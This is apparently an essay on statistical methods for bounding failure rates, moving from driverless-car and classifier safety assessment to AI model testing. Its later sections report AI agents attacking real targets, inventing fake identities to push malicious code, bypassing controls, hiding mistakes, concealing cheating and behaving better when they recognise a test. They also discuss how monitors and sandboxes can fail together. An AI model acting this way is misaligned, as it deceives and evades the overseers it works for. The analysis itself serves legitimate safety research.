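A 90% prior belief that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is very strong. Supporting that death rate directly at 95% confidence would take 27.5 billion death-free miles. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles. Even if all those miles had been realistic, death-free and driven by one version of the system, they would support a rate of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, nearly three times the target rate.

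Zhao and colleagues instead propose relying on a separate safety system that uses no machine learning. A learned driving system is too complex to prove correct, but a monitor that only brings the car to a safe stop might be simple enough. Engineers could verify it by conventional methods and estimate θ from how often similarly verified systems turned out to have no safety faults. This works only if the monitor can prevent the deaths that the learned part would otherwise cause. Retraining the learned part also changes which dangerous situations the monitor has to handle, so the monitor's old record may no longer apply.

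Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems with learned components, list reasons to doubt such evidence, such as too little test coverage or the assessor's bias. They wrote that methods for calculating how these doubts affect confidence are "very much a research topic", and that engineers often have to judge the doubts qualitatively. An assessor who follows their advice might have a well-argued case but no defensible value for θ.

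Another possible source of a prior for CBI is the trend in disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports, which contained 528 disengagements. After correcting the models for past errors, they estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They considered this useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger, and they may become less alert as the car improves. The latest update could also have made the car much worse without affecting the trend until the next failure. A growth model could supply a prior only if its "99% confidence" predictions had proved right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely checked.

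No-worse-than beliefs are sometimes easier to defend. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence:

- The developers fixed known defects and changed nothing else. The doubt then depends on how often similar fixes have made things worse.
- They added an independent safety monitor, so the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed.
- They tested in conditions deliberately harsher than real use.

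Retraining a neural network does not fit the first of these well, because it can change the car's behaviour everywhere at once.

The seasonal example relies on an argument like the third. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues chose φ = 90% because adverse scenarios, such as rain or darkness, made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. If the car fails with probability a in adverse scenarios and c in ordinary ones, its overall failure probability is 0.14a + 0.86c in winter and 0.09a + 0.91c in summer. The winter probability is higher by 0.05 × (a − c), so summer is safer whenever a is greater than c and both stay the same across the seasons. The percentages do not show how likely those two conditions are, so the 90% remains a judgement.

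Daniels and Tudor would probably reject all these estimates. They quote a guidance document that excludes methods for predicting reliability from development records, because the available ones "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". CBI does not answer this objection, because it is conservative only about the parts of the prior that the assessor leaves unspecified. The researchers who developed CBI accept much of the objection, and in 2019 Zhao and colleagues called the question of how to support strong enough prior beliefs about autonomous vehicles "an unsolved problem".

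An assessor may also choose a belief because of the answer it gives. In the two-city example, raising φ from 95% to 99% cuts the new driving needed from 72 million miles to 19 million, which gives the assessor a strong incentive to choose 99%. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to choose the form of belief that gives the most favourable result, and say that the choice must depend on the prior evidence alone.

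## Conservative Bayesian claims for machine-learning classifiers

The last section counted only deaths as failures and treated each car as a single unit. Much of a driverless car's software consists of classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Developers train a classifier on labelled examples instead of writing rules for it.

A classifier can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing something that is there. The consequences differ, since braking for a shadow is usually a nuisance and failing to brake for a child can be fatal.

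Classifiers often fail. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, found that a recent object detector missed 35% of the people in a large set of driving images. A few thousand labelled images are enough to measure a rate that high, so the harder questions are usually whether the images resemble real use and whether the labels are right. Test length matters again when a classifier's job is to prevent accidents, because it may then need a very low failure probability.

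Nobody can prove an image classifier correct, because nobody has written down which arrangements of pixels show, for example, a pedestrian. The nearest thing to a specification is a set of images that people have labelled. Assessors therefore cannot rely on arguments that the system is fault-free, and normally assume that its failure probability is above zero.

### What each kind of error costs

Salako (2020), in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers*, assigned a loss to each kind of error. Suppose a miss has a loss of 1, a false alarm has a loss of 0.3, and a classifier's average loss is 0.03 per decision. The classifier fails on 0.03 / 0.3 = 10% of decisions if all its errors are false alarms, but on only 3% if they are all misses. Among classifiers with the same average loss, the most reliable one makes only the errors with the larger loss,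 so an assessor who looks only at accuracy would choose it.

Salako also applied conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to a classifier that has already made errors. The assessor states one number, μ, the prior probability of seeing exactly the observed sequence of k failures and r successes. The worst-case prior is then a single point, the largest failure probability u for which

uᵏ(1 − u)ʳ = μ

If a classifier has failed twice in 100 decisions, μ can be at most 0.02² × 0.98⁹⁸ = 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. An assessor who estimates μ at 10⁻⁵ gets a worst-case failure probability of 5.7% for the next decision, nearly three times the observed 2%. Choosing 10⁻⁵ over 3 × 10⁻⁵ seems hard to defend, and Salako listed justifying such estimates as an outstanding challenge. The result also covers all kinds of error together.

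### A log from a vehicle's safety monitor

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, separate the two kinds of error. Their example is a monitor that checks each plan made by a car's main driving software, and either allows it or intervenes. Each decision has one of three outcomes:

- a false alarm, with unknown probability P;
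- a miss, with unknown probability Q;
- a correct decision, with probability 1 − P − Q.

P and Q are shares of all decisions. Their sum is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), with each decision counted as a demand. The probability of a particular log of n decisions with k₁ false alarms and k₂ misses is

P^k₁ × Q^k₂ × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k₁ − k₂)

If the log records only the total number of failures, k, the formula becomes (P + Q)ᵏ × (1 − P − Q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the assessor can no longer distinguish P from Q.

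Their invented log covers one version of the software in one set of conditions, such as dry daytime driving at city intersections at 10 to 15 metres per second. Its 50,000 decisions include two false alarms and two misses. By the classical method, four failures in 50,000 give a 95% upper bound on the pfd of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Errors would still be frequent in use. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second would get through 50,000 in 83 minutes, so four errors amount to about three an hour.

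Analysts must judge whether each of the monitor's decisions was right. If the monitor allowed a plan and nothing else intervened, the car's later records show whether the plan was safe. If the monitor intervened, a safe outcome does not show that the intervention was necessary, so analysts must use the data from before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it.

In one logged decision, the car is moving at 14.8 metres per second, 22.4 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second. The monitor intervenes, but the plan was safe in simulation, so this is a false alarm. Two decisions later, at 20.9 metres, the monitor allows the plan, but the later records show that it should have intervened, so this is a miss.

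The simulation labels only the decisions in which the monitor intervened, so its errors distort the count of false alarms. The count of misses depends on recorded events, which are more trustworthy. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which Waymo simulated what its cars would have done if a human had not taken over. They accept that such simulations may not be definitive, but their model assumes that every label is correct.

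### Prior beliefs about two probabilities

The assessor states a confidence that P + Q meets an engineering goal, as in the car examples, and adds a lower bound. The bound can apply only to the total, so that P + Q cannot be below some tiny value, or to each kind of error separately, so that neither P nor Q can be below its own tiny value.

Either kind of floor needs evidence. Salako and Muhammad mention a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six data sets. Errors persisted throughout, which supports a floor above zero for similar detectors. Setting a separate floor for each kind of error requires separate records of false alarms and misses.

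Their four theorems cover the four combinations of floor and log. In all of them the worst-case confidence that the pfd is at most b is

a × L₂ / (a × L₂ + (1 − a) × L₁)

Here a is the prior confidence that the classifier meets the goal. L₂ is the smallest probability of the observed log among classifiers that meet the goal, and L₁ is the largest such probability among classifiers that miss the claim. The theorems differ only in which classifiers the floor allows and in the formula for the log's probability.

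If the log contains no failures, the four theorems give the same result. With the beliefs and claim from the car example (90% confidence in a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰), the monitor needs 69 million failure-free decisions, the same as the number of death-free miles the car needed.

Logs that record the type of each failure and logs that omit it lead to different conclusions as soon as one failure occurs. Salako and Muhammad considered a monitor that fails once after reaching 95% confidence in some bound, and asked how many more correct decisions would restore that confidence. If the log records the type of the failure and the assessor has a floor only for the total, no number is enough, because the assessor's beliefs allow for a good classifier that never raises false alarms, and a single false alarm rules it out. With a floor for each kind of error, the number is finite but can be very large.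 After 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, the monitor needs more than 10 trillion further correct decisions if the log records the type, but only about 9 billion if it doesn't.

The requirement is smaller because there is less information. Over 900 billion decisions, a monitor exactly at the goal would fail about 98 times, so one failure of unknown type is no evidence against it. But if that failure was a false alarm, it is strong evidence against a monitor whose failures are nearly all misses.

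### How a missing label inflates a claim

The effect is easier to follow in the 50,000-decision log, which has four failures. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the monitor's pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, thinks neither P nor Q can be below 10⁻⁶, and wants to claim a pfd of at most 5 × 10⁻⁴.

If the log does not give their types:

1. The good monitor that is least likely to produce this log has both probabilities at the floor, for a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁶. It produces the log with probability (2 × 10⁻⁶)⁴ × 0.905 = 1.4 × 10⁻²³.
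2. The bad monitor that is most likely to produce it has a pfd just above 5 × 10⁻⁴, which gives (5 × 10⁻⁴)⁴ × 1.38 × 10⁻¹¹ = 8.6 × 10⁻²⁵.
3. The odds that the claim holds are 9 × (1.4 × 10⁻²³ / 8.6 × 10⁻²⁵), or about 151 to 1, so the confidence is 99.3%.

If all four failures were misses:

1. The least likely good monitor now has Q at 10⁻⁶ and P at 9.9 × 10⁻⁵. It hardly ever misses, and it would raise about five false alarms in 50,000 decisions. The probability of four misses and no false alarms is (10⁻⁶)⁴ × 0.0067 = 6.7 × 10⁻²⁷.
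2. The most likely bad monitor has Q near 5 × 10⁻⁴ and P at 10⁻⁶, which gives 8.6 × 10⁻²⁵, as before.
3. The odds are 9 × (6.7 × 10⁻²⁷ / 8.6 × 10⁻²⁵) = 0.071, so the confidence is 6.6%.

| What the log records about the four failures | Worst-case confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Only that there were four | 99.3% |
| Two false alarms and two misses | 99.3% |
| One false alarm and three misses | 98.5% |
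| Four misses | 6.6% |

The 99.3% for the first log comes from a worst-case prior, but that prior is the worst only for a model in which all failures are alike. An assessor therefore can't conclude from the prior alone that 99.3% is safe. Salako and Muhammad had already called the conservatism of CBI "relative, not absolute" in 2025.

Salako and Muhammad prove that an assessor who does not know the failure types can stay conservative by calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures and reporting the lowest. In this example the lowest is 6.6%, which is pessimistic if there were two failures of each type.

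The 6.6% depends heavily on the floor on Q. If the assessor could show that no monitor of this kind has a Q below 10⁻⁵, instead of 10⁻⁶, the confidence after four misses would be 99.9%. Evidence about how rarely the best comparable classifiers make each kind of error may therefore be more useful than a longer log.

The problem extends beyond error types. In a 2026 paper that Salako and Muhammad discuss, Popov compared CBI with a Bayesian model that tracks a vehicle's separate operating modes, and found that CBI without the modes was not always more cautious. Near misses, uncertain labels and missing details about driving conditions could presumably mislead an assessor similarly, but the four theorems do not cover them. The theorems also do not cover dependence between successive decisions, which Salako and Muhammad examine separately, finding results like those described earlier for correlated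 tests.

They also describe their targets as illustrative. Nobody has yet worked out how a monitor's pfd per decision translates into crashes per mile.

### Estimates built from robustness

The CBI studies of cars left open where an assessor's prior beliefs should come from. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, tried to supply them by testing a neural network around each known input. A network is robust near an input if small changes, such as slightly altering an image's pixels, do not change its answer. Robustness alone is not reliability, since a network that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust. The method therefore compares each answer with the true label:

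1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell has the same true label.
2. Estimate from the operational profile how likely the next real input is to fall in each cell.
3. Draw random inputs inside each cell and count how many the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its likelihood and add up the results.

If 99% of real inputs fall in cells with a 0.1% error rate and 1% fall in cells with a 20% error rate, the failure probability is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.3%, and two-thirds of it comes from the 1% of inputs in the high-error cells.

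Zhao and colleagues applied the method to several data sets, including points in a square that stood for traffic lights, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10):

| Data set | Error on ordinary test set | Average error over cells | Estimate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| Small photographs | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

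For photographs, the ordinary test misses most of the network's failures, because the network often misclassifies slightly altered versions of images that it classifies correctly.

The first row is harder to accept. If the test points represent real use, as Zhao and colleagues assume, 1.8% is a fair estimate of the failure probability, and the method's answer is less than a third of that. One likely reason is that the method labels each cell containing no data with the network's most frequent prediction there, so a network that is wrong throughout an empty cell counts as correct. Zhao and colleagues call this a strong assumption and suggest paying people to label suspicious regions.

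Their confidence bound for the same row also looks too tight. They report an estimate of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give a bound of 0.88%. The published bound fits only if the listed variance is a standard deviation.

The number of cells is another obstacle. A square with 250 cells on each side has 62,500, a cube would have 15.6 million, and even a small image has hundreds of dimensions. For the images, the researchers compressed each one to 8 or 16 numbers, examined only the most-used cells (170,000 for digits and 23,000 for photographs) and gave no confidence bound.

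*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground robot. It starts with a safety target for the whole vehicle and uses fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident, to work out how reliable the classifier has to be. This provides part of the link between a classifier's errors and accidents that the monitor example lacks. The robustness estimate could support a belief that a failure probability is below about 1%, but it cannot yet support anything like the 90% confidence in 10⁻¹⁰ that the monitor example assumes.

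### Separate estimates for each driving situation

A single failure probability also averages over good and bad conditions. CUBICS, which Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, instead keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as weather and time of day. They tested it on the object detector, counting each person in the images as one trial:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
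|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The estimates use a flat prior, which gives (5 + 1) / (22 + 2) for fog. The overall figure of 65.3% looks very precise because it comes from 24,650 people, but only 22 of them were in fog at dawn or dusk. CUBICS reports an uncertainty of 2 / (total + 2) for each estimate, which is 8.3% for fog and 0.01% for all images together. It can also combine the situations into one overall figure, weighted by how often each occurs. For people this gives the same 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because it accounts for how little is known about the rare situations.

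Engineers can use the results to decide where to collect more images or restrict the car's use. The results are not conservative in the CBI sense, because CUBICS uses a flat prior instead of the worst case. CUBICS also treats each person as an independent trial, although the images contained more than two people on average and a dark or blurred image could hide all of them. The published test counts only misses, so a detector that reported people everywhere would score perfectly.

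The method depends on identifying the conditions correctly, and a small mistake can hide a bad result. Suppose the software labels 1% of the clear daytime cases as fog at dawn or dusk. That adds 42 people to the foggy group, about 27 of them detected. The estimate for fog rises from 25% to about 50%, and its reported uncertainty falls from 8.3% to 3%. By Herd and colleagues' formulas, the foggy estimate therefore becomes both more favourable and apparently more certain, although they concluded from simulations that such mistakes mainly erode the benefit of separate estimates without causing overconfidence. When the software is unsure of the conditions, CUBICS divides each observation among the candidates, for example 0.8 to one and 0.2 to another. This helps only if those probabilities are accurate, and fog could easily make the conditions, as well as the people, harder to recognize.

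## What the results imply for claims about AI failure rates

A classifier picks from a fixed list of answers, but a large language model can write almost any text, and an AI agent (a language model that can also run programs and use websites) can do almost anything a person can do at a computer. Nobody can list all the ways language models and agents might fail. Developers can test these systems far more cheaply than engineers can test aircraft or cars, but the systems also handle far more requests once they are in use. A test with no failures can therefore be consistent with a very large number of failures after release.

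### Published tests with no failures

AI companies usually publish test results with each new model, often in a document called a system card. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine such disclosures and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. Both numbers are needed to calculate a bound on the failure rate.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), an engineering paper, not a safety one, does give an upper bound on a failure rate. It describes a program that uses language models to translate ordinary language into SysML v2, a language for modelling engineered systems, and repeats the work until a checker finds no errors. The program succeeded in all 604 cases, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.49%. The paper limits this bound to cases like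 those it tested, which came from four models.

Since 604 is four times 151, each model probably handled the same 151 prompts. A prompt that is hard for one model may well be hard for all four. If only the prompts count as independent trials, the bound rises to 2%.

In a safety test from July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models. According to *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026), every attack on a real target outside the exercise came from two of the models. The other five therefore had no such failures, in about 17 runs each if AISI divided the runs equally.

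In the third example, Kaur calculates what a developer could claim if a model gave no harmful answer to any request in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

| Test | Trials without failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five models in the AISI exercise, if the runs were divided equally | 17 | 16% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% |
| Translation into SysML v2 | 604 | 0.49% |

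Failure-free tests also cannot show that the failure rate is above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard lower bound is zero when a sample contains no harmful output.

Kaur also calculated how far a clean result should change an assessor's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either one request in 1,000 or one in 2,000. It would pass AdvBench 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by only 1.3. If the two rates are one in 100 and one in 200, a pass multiplies the same odds by 13.7.

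Kaur correctly concludes that when failures are common, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, but this is easy to misread. A model with a 1% failure rate would average 5.2 failures on 520 prompts, so a single failure and a clean result are both evidence for the lower rate, with the clean result stronger.

### From a bound to a number of failures

Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 test requests without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its failure rate. If the chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users who each make one request, the bound allows up to 360,000 failures a week.

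| Test requests without failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a week at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,600 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 36 |
| 3.6 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 |

The true number could be zero in every row. The last column is the most that the test leaves open, at 95% confidence.

The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so its 0.57% bound does not apply to requests for recipes. If one request in 10,000 is like those in AdvBench, the chatbot receives 120,000 of them a week, and a failure rate of 0.57% would produce about 690 harmful answers.

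Whether 690 a week is acceptable depends on what the answers contain. Kaur suggests setting the length of the test by how bad a mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the assessor starts with even odds that the model is safe, a failure-free test must multiply those odds by 100 to justify release. This takes 915 prompts if the assessor compares a failure rate of 1% with half that rate, 9,204 for a rate of 0.1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%.

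Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts and concludes that no ordinary benchmark can certify safety against failures much rarer than 1 in 100,000. But a developer who generates prompts and grades responses automatically can probably run far more, in which case the main concern becomes the quality of the prompts and the grading.

A failure rate per hour makes more sense for agents, which may work for hours on one task. A company that runs 30,000 agents at once would need about 11 years to collect the three billion failure-free hours that support the aviation target at 95% confidence. In one failure-free month it would collect 21.9 million hours, enough to support a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

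These hours count fully as evidence only if the agents fail independently, but the agents are copies of the same model and can influence each other. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls and coordinated their actions in what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident" involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. When agents act together, 30,000 of them may provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate trials.

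### Misbehaviour that a short test can measure

Much of the misbehaviour that testers now see is far more frequent than these rates. In the AISI exercise, agents attacked real targets in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

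At a rate of 8%, a test of about 35 runs has a 95% chance of showing at least one such attack, so the test does not need to be long.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The numerator should still be 10, since several actions in one run probably have the same cause. The 8% rate also does not apply to ordinary use, because AISI gave the agents live internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyber misuse to measure what the models could do.

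Incident reports cannot supply a failure rate because they describe failures without giving the number of trials. In September 2026 OpenAI published six accounts of models behaving in unexpected or unauthorised ways, such as hiding mistakes from users. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company cautioned that the accounts are not evidence of how often misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended) occurs. A typical benchmark result does include the number of trials, but it contains no failures.

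If a developer fixes such a problem, 299 runs without a failure would support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. A company can complete that many runs in days, but the result depends on the runs being a fair sample of real use.

### Which assumptions AI tests break

Language models suit the statistical model's assumption of independent tests unusually well. A developer can start every conversation from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones, which is what makes tests of reactor protection systems close to independent. The developer can also run thousands of copies at once. The other assumptions are harder to satisfy.

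Grading AI answers breaks the assumption that the oracle detects every failure. Checking 10 million answers by hand, at one minute each, would take 167,000 hours, or more than 80 people working for a year. Developers of large tests therefore need automatic graders, often other language models. If a grader misses half of the failures, the true bound on the failure rate is twice as large. To show at 95% confidence that a grader misses less than 1% of failures, a developer must test it on 299 known failures and find that it catches them all. Even then, the grader may do much worse on kinds of failure that nobody has recognised yet.

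The grading rule also defines what counts as a failure. Kaur points out that a stricter grader, which flags borderline answers, raises the measured failure rate without any change in the model. Two companies that both report zero failures in 10,000 requests may have used different definitions of failure.

Test prompts are often not fully independent, because developers commonly write a few templates and generate many variations of each. In Kaur's example, each template has 25 variations whose results have a correlation of 0.1. By the usual correction, which Kaur treats as an approximation, 520 such prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, so the bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

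Even the definition of a trial can be unclear. In Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, four out of 328 prompts produced an answer that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the failure rate per answer from the published numbers.

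Frequent updates break the assumption that the tested system is the one in use. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, complained that "the release cycle has gotten too fast". Updates weaken evidence from real use much more than evidence from automated tests, because a developer can rerun three million requests on every version. If the company with 30,000 agents changed the model every month, no version could support a bound below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 140 times the aviation target.

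Some users look for failures on purpose, which breaks the assumption that test inputs follow the operational profile. Flight computers have to cope with bad weather, but nobody chooses the weather to trigger a fault. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions only in response to an unusual wording that appears in one request in 100 million. A test of 10 million representative requests would miss it 90% of the time. With 1.2 billion requests a week, it would cause about 12 failures. If somebody then published the wording and 12,000 people tried it the following week, the failure rate would rise a thousandfold, although neither the model nor the test had changed.

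Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. On average, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

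Testers can search for failures deliberately, which is called red-teaming. A team that adapts each prompt to the last answer has run only one trial, however many prompts it sends. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If this team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. If the team could break 85% of safe models and still 90% of unsafe ones, its failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 0.15 / 0.1 = 1.5.

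One failed campaign by a good team can thus provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. But measuring the 90% requires testing the team on models known to be unsafe, and Kaur writes that almost no laboratory reports this figure. The 10% is even harder to estimate, because it requires models known to be safe.

Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use, which breaks the assumption that the failure rate is the same in both. In the AISI case, newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, which could be improved training or the newer models' awareness of the evaluation. Running the same test again cannot settle this, since either could produce a clean result.

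As with any test that might be invalid, this limits the confidence that even an endless run of clean results can give. If θ is the assessor's prior confidence that a model is safe, and r is the chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well throughout, the limit is

θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × r)

| Chance r that a dangerous model behaves well in the test | Limit if θ = 50% | Limit if θ = 90% |
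|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 94.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% |

An assessor who thinks a dangerous model has a 50% chance of noticing the test cannot raise their confidence from 50% to more than 66.7%, even with a billion clean trials. For such an assessor, evidence that lowers r would raise confidence far more than additional prompts would. OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and that they set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

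### What prior evidence could add

Conservative Bayesian inference mainly saves test time, which matters less when tests are easy to run. An assessor who is 90% sure that a model fails on at most one request in a million needs about 266,000 requests without a failure to be 99% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, compared with about 460,000 without the prior belief. A developer with an automatic grader can probably run either test. Prior evidence would be more useful if it reduced doubts about whether the grading is accurate, whether the test requests represent real use, and whether the model can tell it is being tested.

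Developers often argue that a new model is at least as safe as its predecessor. This is a no-worse-than belief, like the one about a car's software update, and it can be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the new model was more deceptive about what it had or had not done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

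In the car example, the old record reduced the testing needed only if the assessor was at least 95% confident that the new version was no worse. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for development methods, a developer would need 18 successive models, each no worse than its predecessor, to justify 95% confidence that the next would be no worse. If one model in the record had been worse than its predecessor, the developer would need 37 others that were not.

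OpenAI found the regression before release, so an assessor could reasonably be more confident in a successor that has passed the same tests. However, the tests can only compare behaviour that occurs often enough to measure. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each model. Distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% would take about 370,000 each. The belief that a new model is no worse than its predecessor is therefore easiest to support for common failures, which the developer can measure directly on the new model anyway.

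Companies also rely on several safeguards at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safeguards designed so that if one fails, others help prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alert. They include training the model to behave well, isolating it in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) and monitoring its reasoning and actions.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, the monitor misses 1% of attempts and the sandbox fails to contain 1%. If the monitor and sandbox fail independently, the probability that a harmful attempt gets past both is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per task. But if the monitor misses the most skilful 1% of attempts, the sandbox may fail on the same ones. The probability is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher, although each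 layer's measured failure rate is the same.

As with separately written programs, a shared difficulty makes the layers fail together, and here its likely source is the model itself. OpenAI notes that a monitor works better when a model states its intention to cheat in its written reasoning. So when a model learns to hide its plans, alignment has failed and monitoring is weaker too. One of OpenAI's six reports describes a similar case, in which an unreleased model passed on instructions during training to conceal cheating.

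AI developers, unlike aircraft designers, can stage attacks on the whole arrangement and count how often all the layers fail together. To support a joint failure rate of at most one in 10,000 attempts at 95% confidence, they need about 30,000 staged attempts without a breach. OpenAI says it continuously has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems. Such tests can replace the assumption of independence with a measurement, as long as the staged attempts are as skilful as real ones would be. A future model may be more skilful than any of the attackers, in which case the measured rate would be too low.

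Staged release is the third source of evidence. OpenAI tests models in sandboxes, then lets employees use them for practical work, then releases them to the public, with a safety review before each step. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in a million requests. It would have a 37% chance of getting through a first stage of a million requests without failing. If the company then released it to 1.2 billion people, it would cause about 1,200 failures in the first week. The model would have only a 0.005% chance of getting through a second stage of 10 million requests without failing.

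Stopping a release at the first failure works only if somebody notices the failure. If the company detects one failure in ten, about ten will occur on average before it stops the release, which may be too many for a failure such as leaking stolen data.

The record from one stage also doesn't fully apply to the next. OpenAI says it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as access widens. A month without harm in a sandbox is evidence about the model and the sandbox together, just as miles driven under supervision are evidence about a car and its safety driver together. To apply that record to public use, an assessor would need to know how many harmful attempts the sandbox had blocked.

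### Probability in AI safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The nuclear industry has long used safety cases, and the one for Sizewell B had to support a numerical probability of failure on demand. AI companies have started to adopt them.

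OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only training, not deployment, and include reviews of training data, tamper-proof records of what agents do, approval by senior leaders, written dissents and investigations of misalignment incidents.

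Most of these measures concern how people develop and supervise a model, so they resemble aviation's development assurance more than its 10⁻⁹ target. They may well make models safer, but, as with DO-178C, an assessor cannot derive a failure rate from compliance with them.

Assurance researchers have looked for ways to attach probabilities to such arguments. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes that every step of a safety argument should be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. Doubt then lies in the individual claims and their evidence, where assessors can examine it. The paper treats confidence as how strongly someone believes the argument's main conclusion, which is naturally expressed as a probability.

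Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on part of an argument that an AI system could not cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Its top-level claim was that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They combined the confidence in seven components in two ways:

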